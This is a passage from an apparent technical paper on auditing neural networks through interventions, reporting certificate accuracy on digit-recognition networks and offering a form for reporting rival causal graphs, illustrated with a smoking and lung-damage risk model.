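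For the certificates, the researchers used networks with a separate unit for each digit, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the network's output. An image needed 13.6 interventions on average, at a total cost of 4.0, compared with 33.9 when interventions were chosen at random with the same stopping rule. The true model was among the candidates for 96 per cent of the images, and every certificate for those images was correct.

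A certificate can be false without warning if the true model isn't among the candidates. In three other networks, every candidate had a particular unit carrying the reading of the first digit, but the network bypassed that unit. Because the candidates all gave the unit the same role, testing it would not have helped the procedure choose between them. When the researchers allowed interventions on this unit and set the higher of their limits on interventions, 97 per cent of the runs ended with a false certificate. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69 per cent of these errors.

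An auditor should therefore always add some random checks. If a certificate is wrong for 5 per cent of the allowed interventions, testing about 60 chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding an error.

This is the most useful of the three positive results for distillation, because an auditor can edit files and rerun f. It still requires a list of candidates that includes the true one, a limited set of possible edits, and reliable ways to make them. In the worst case, the computation also grows exponentially. For the two smoking graphs, the procedure would stop before making any edits, because both graphs make the same predictions for every change to a file. That certificate would be correct, but it would cover only changes to files, and the graphs make different predictions about changes to people's smoking.

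### A form for reporting the result

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state what kind of claim they are making, which assumptions it needs, how uncertain it is, and which alternatives remain. The form below adapts this advice to distilled graphs and adds an entry for the size of the disputed effects. It is filled in for the risk model Ŷ = D.

| Item | Entry for the smoking example |
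|---|---|
| Structure claimed | The arrow from damage to the score is response structure, supported by edits to files. The line between smoking and damage is world structure, supported only by patient records. |
| Noise assumptions | Smoking and damage have a linear relationship with independent Gaussian noise and no unmeasured common cause. The score needs no noise term, because damage reproduces it exactly. |
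| Rival graphs | S → D → Ŷ and S ← D → Ŷ |
| Effects on which the rivals agree | One more unit of damage raises the score by 1. Changing the smoking entry and leaving the scan alone has no effect. |
| Effects on which they differ | If people smoked one unit more, the average score would rise by 0.8 under the first graph and 0 under the second. |
| Intervention that would decide | Offer help with quitting to a random half of a group of smokers, and compare the two halves' later scans and scores. |

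Sampling error would add little to this uncertainty. With 1,000 patients, the 95 per cent interval for the first graph's effect of smoking is about 0.76 to 0.84. Reporting only that interval would suggest far more certainty than the data support, since the other graph gives an effect of 0.

The disputed effect has only two possible values because the form rules out unmeasured common causes. If the builder drops that assumption, the records fit any effect of smoking, including a negative one, because a strong enough hidden cause can account for any gap between that effect and the records. But if the only hidden causes are ones like poverty, which increase both smoking and damage, and smoking doesn't protect the lungs, the effect lies between 0 and 0.8. The builder would report that range instead of the two values.

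The trial would settle the question even if there were hidden causes, because patients are randomly assigned to receive the offer. If the offer reduces smoking by half a unit on average, scores in that group should end up 0.4 lower under the first graph and unchanged under the second. With 200 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1, small enough to distinguish the two graphs. The trial might take years, though, since existing lung damage may not heal and the benefit would come mostly from preventing further damage.

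In this case, a lung specialist would reject the second graph without a trial. The builder can then report 0.8. The rejected graph should stay on the form with the specialist's reason, because the patient records did not exclude it.
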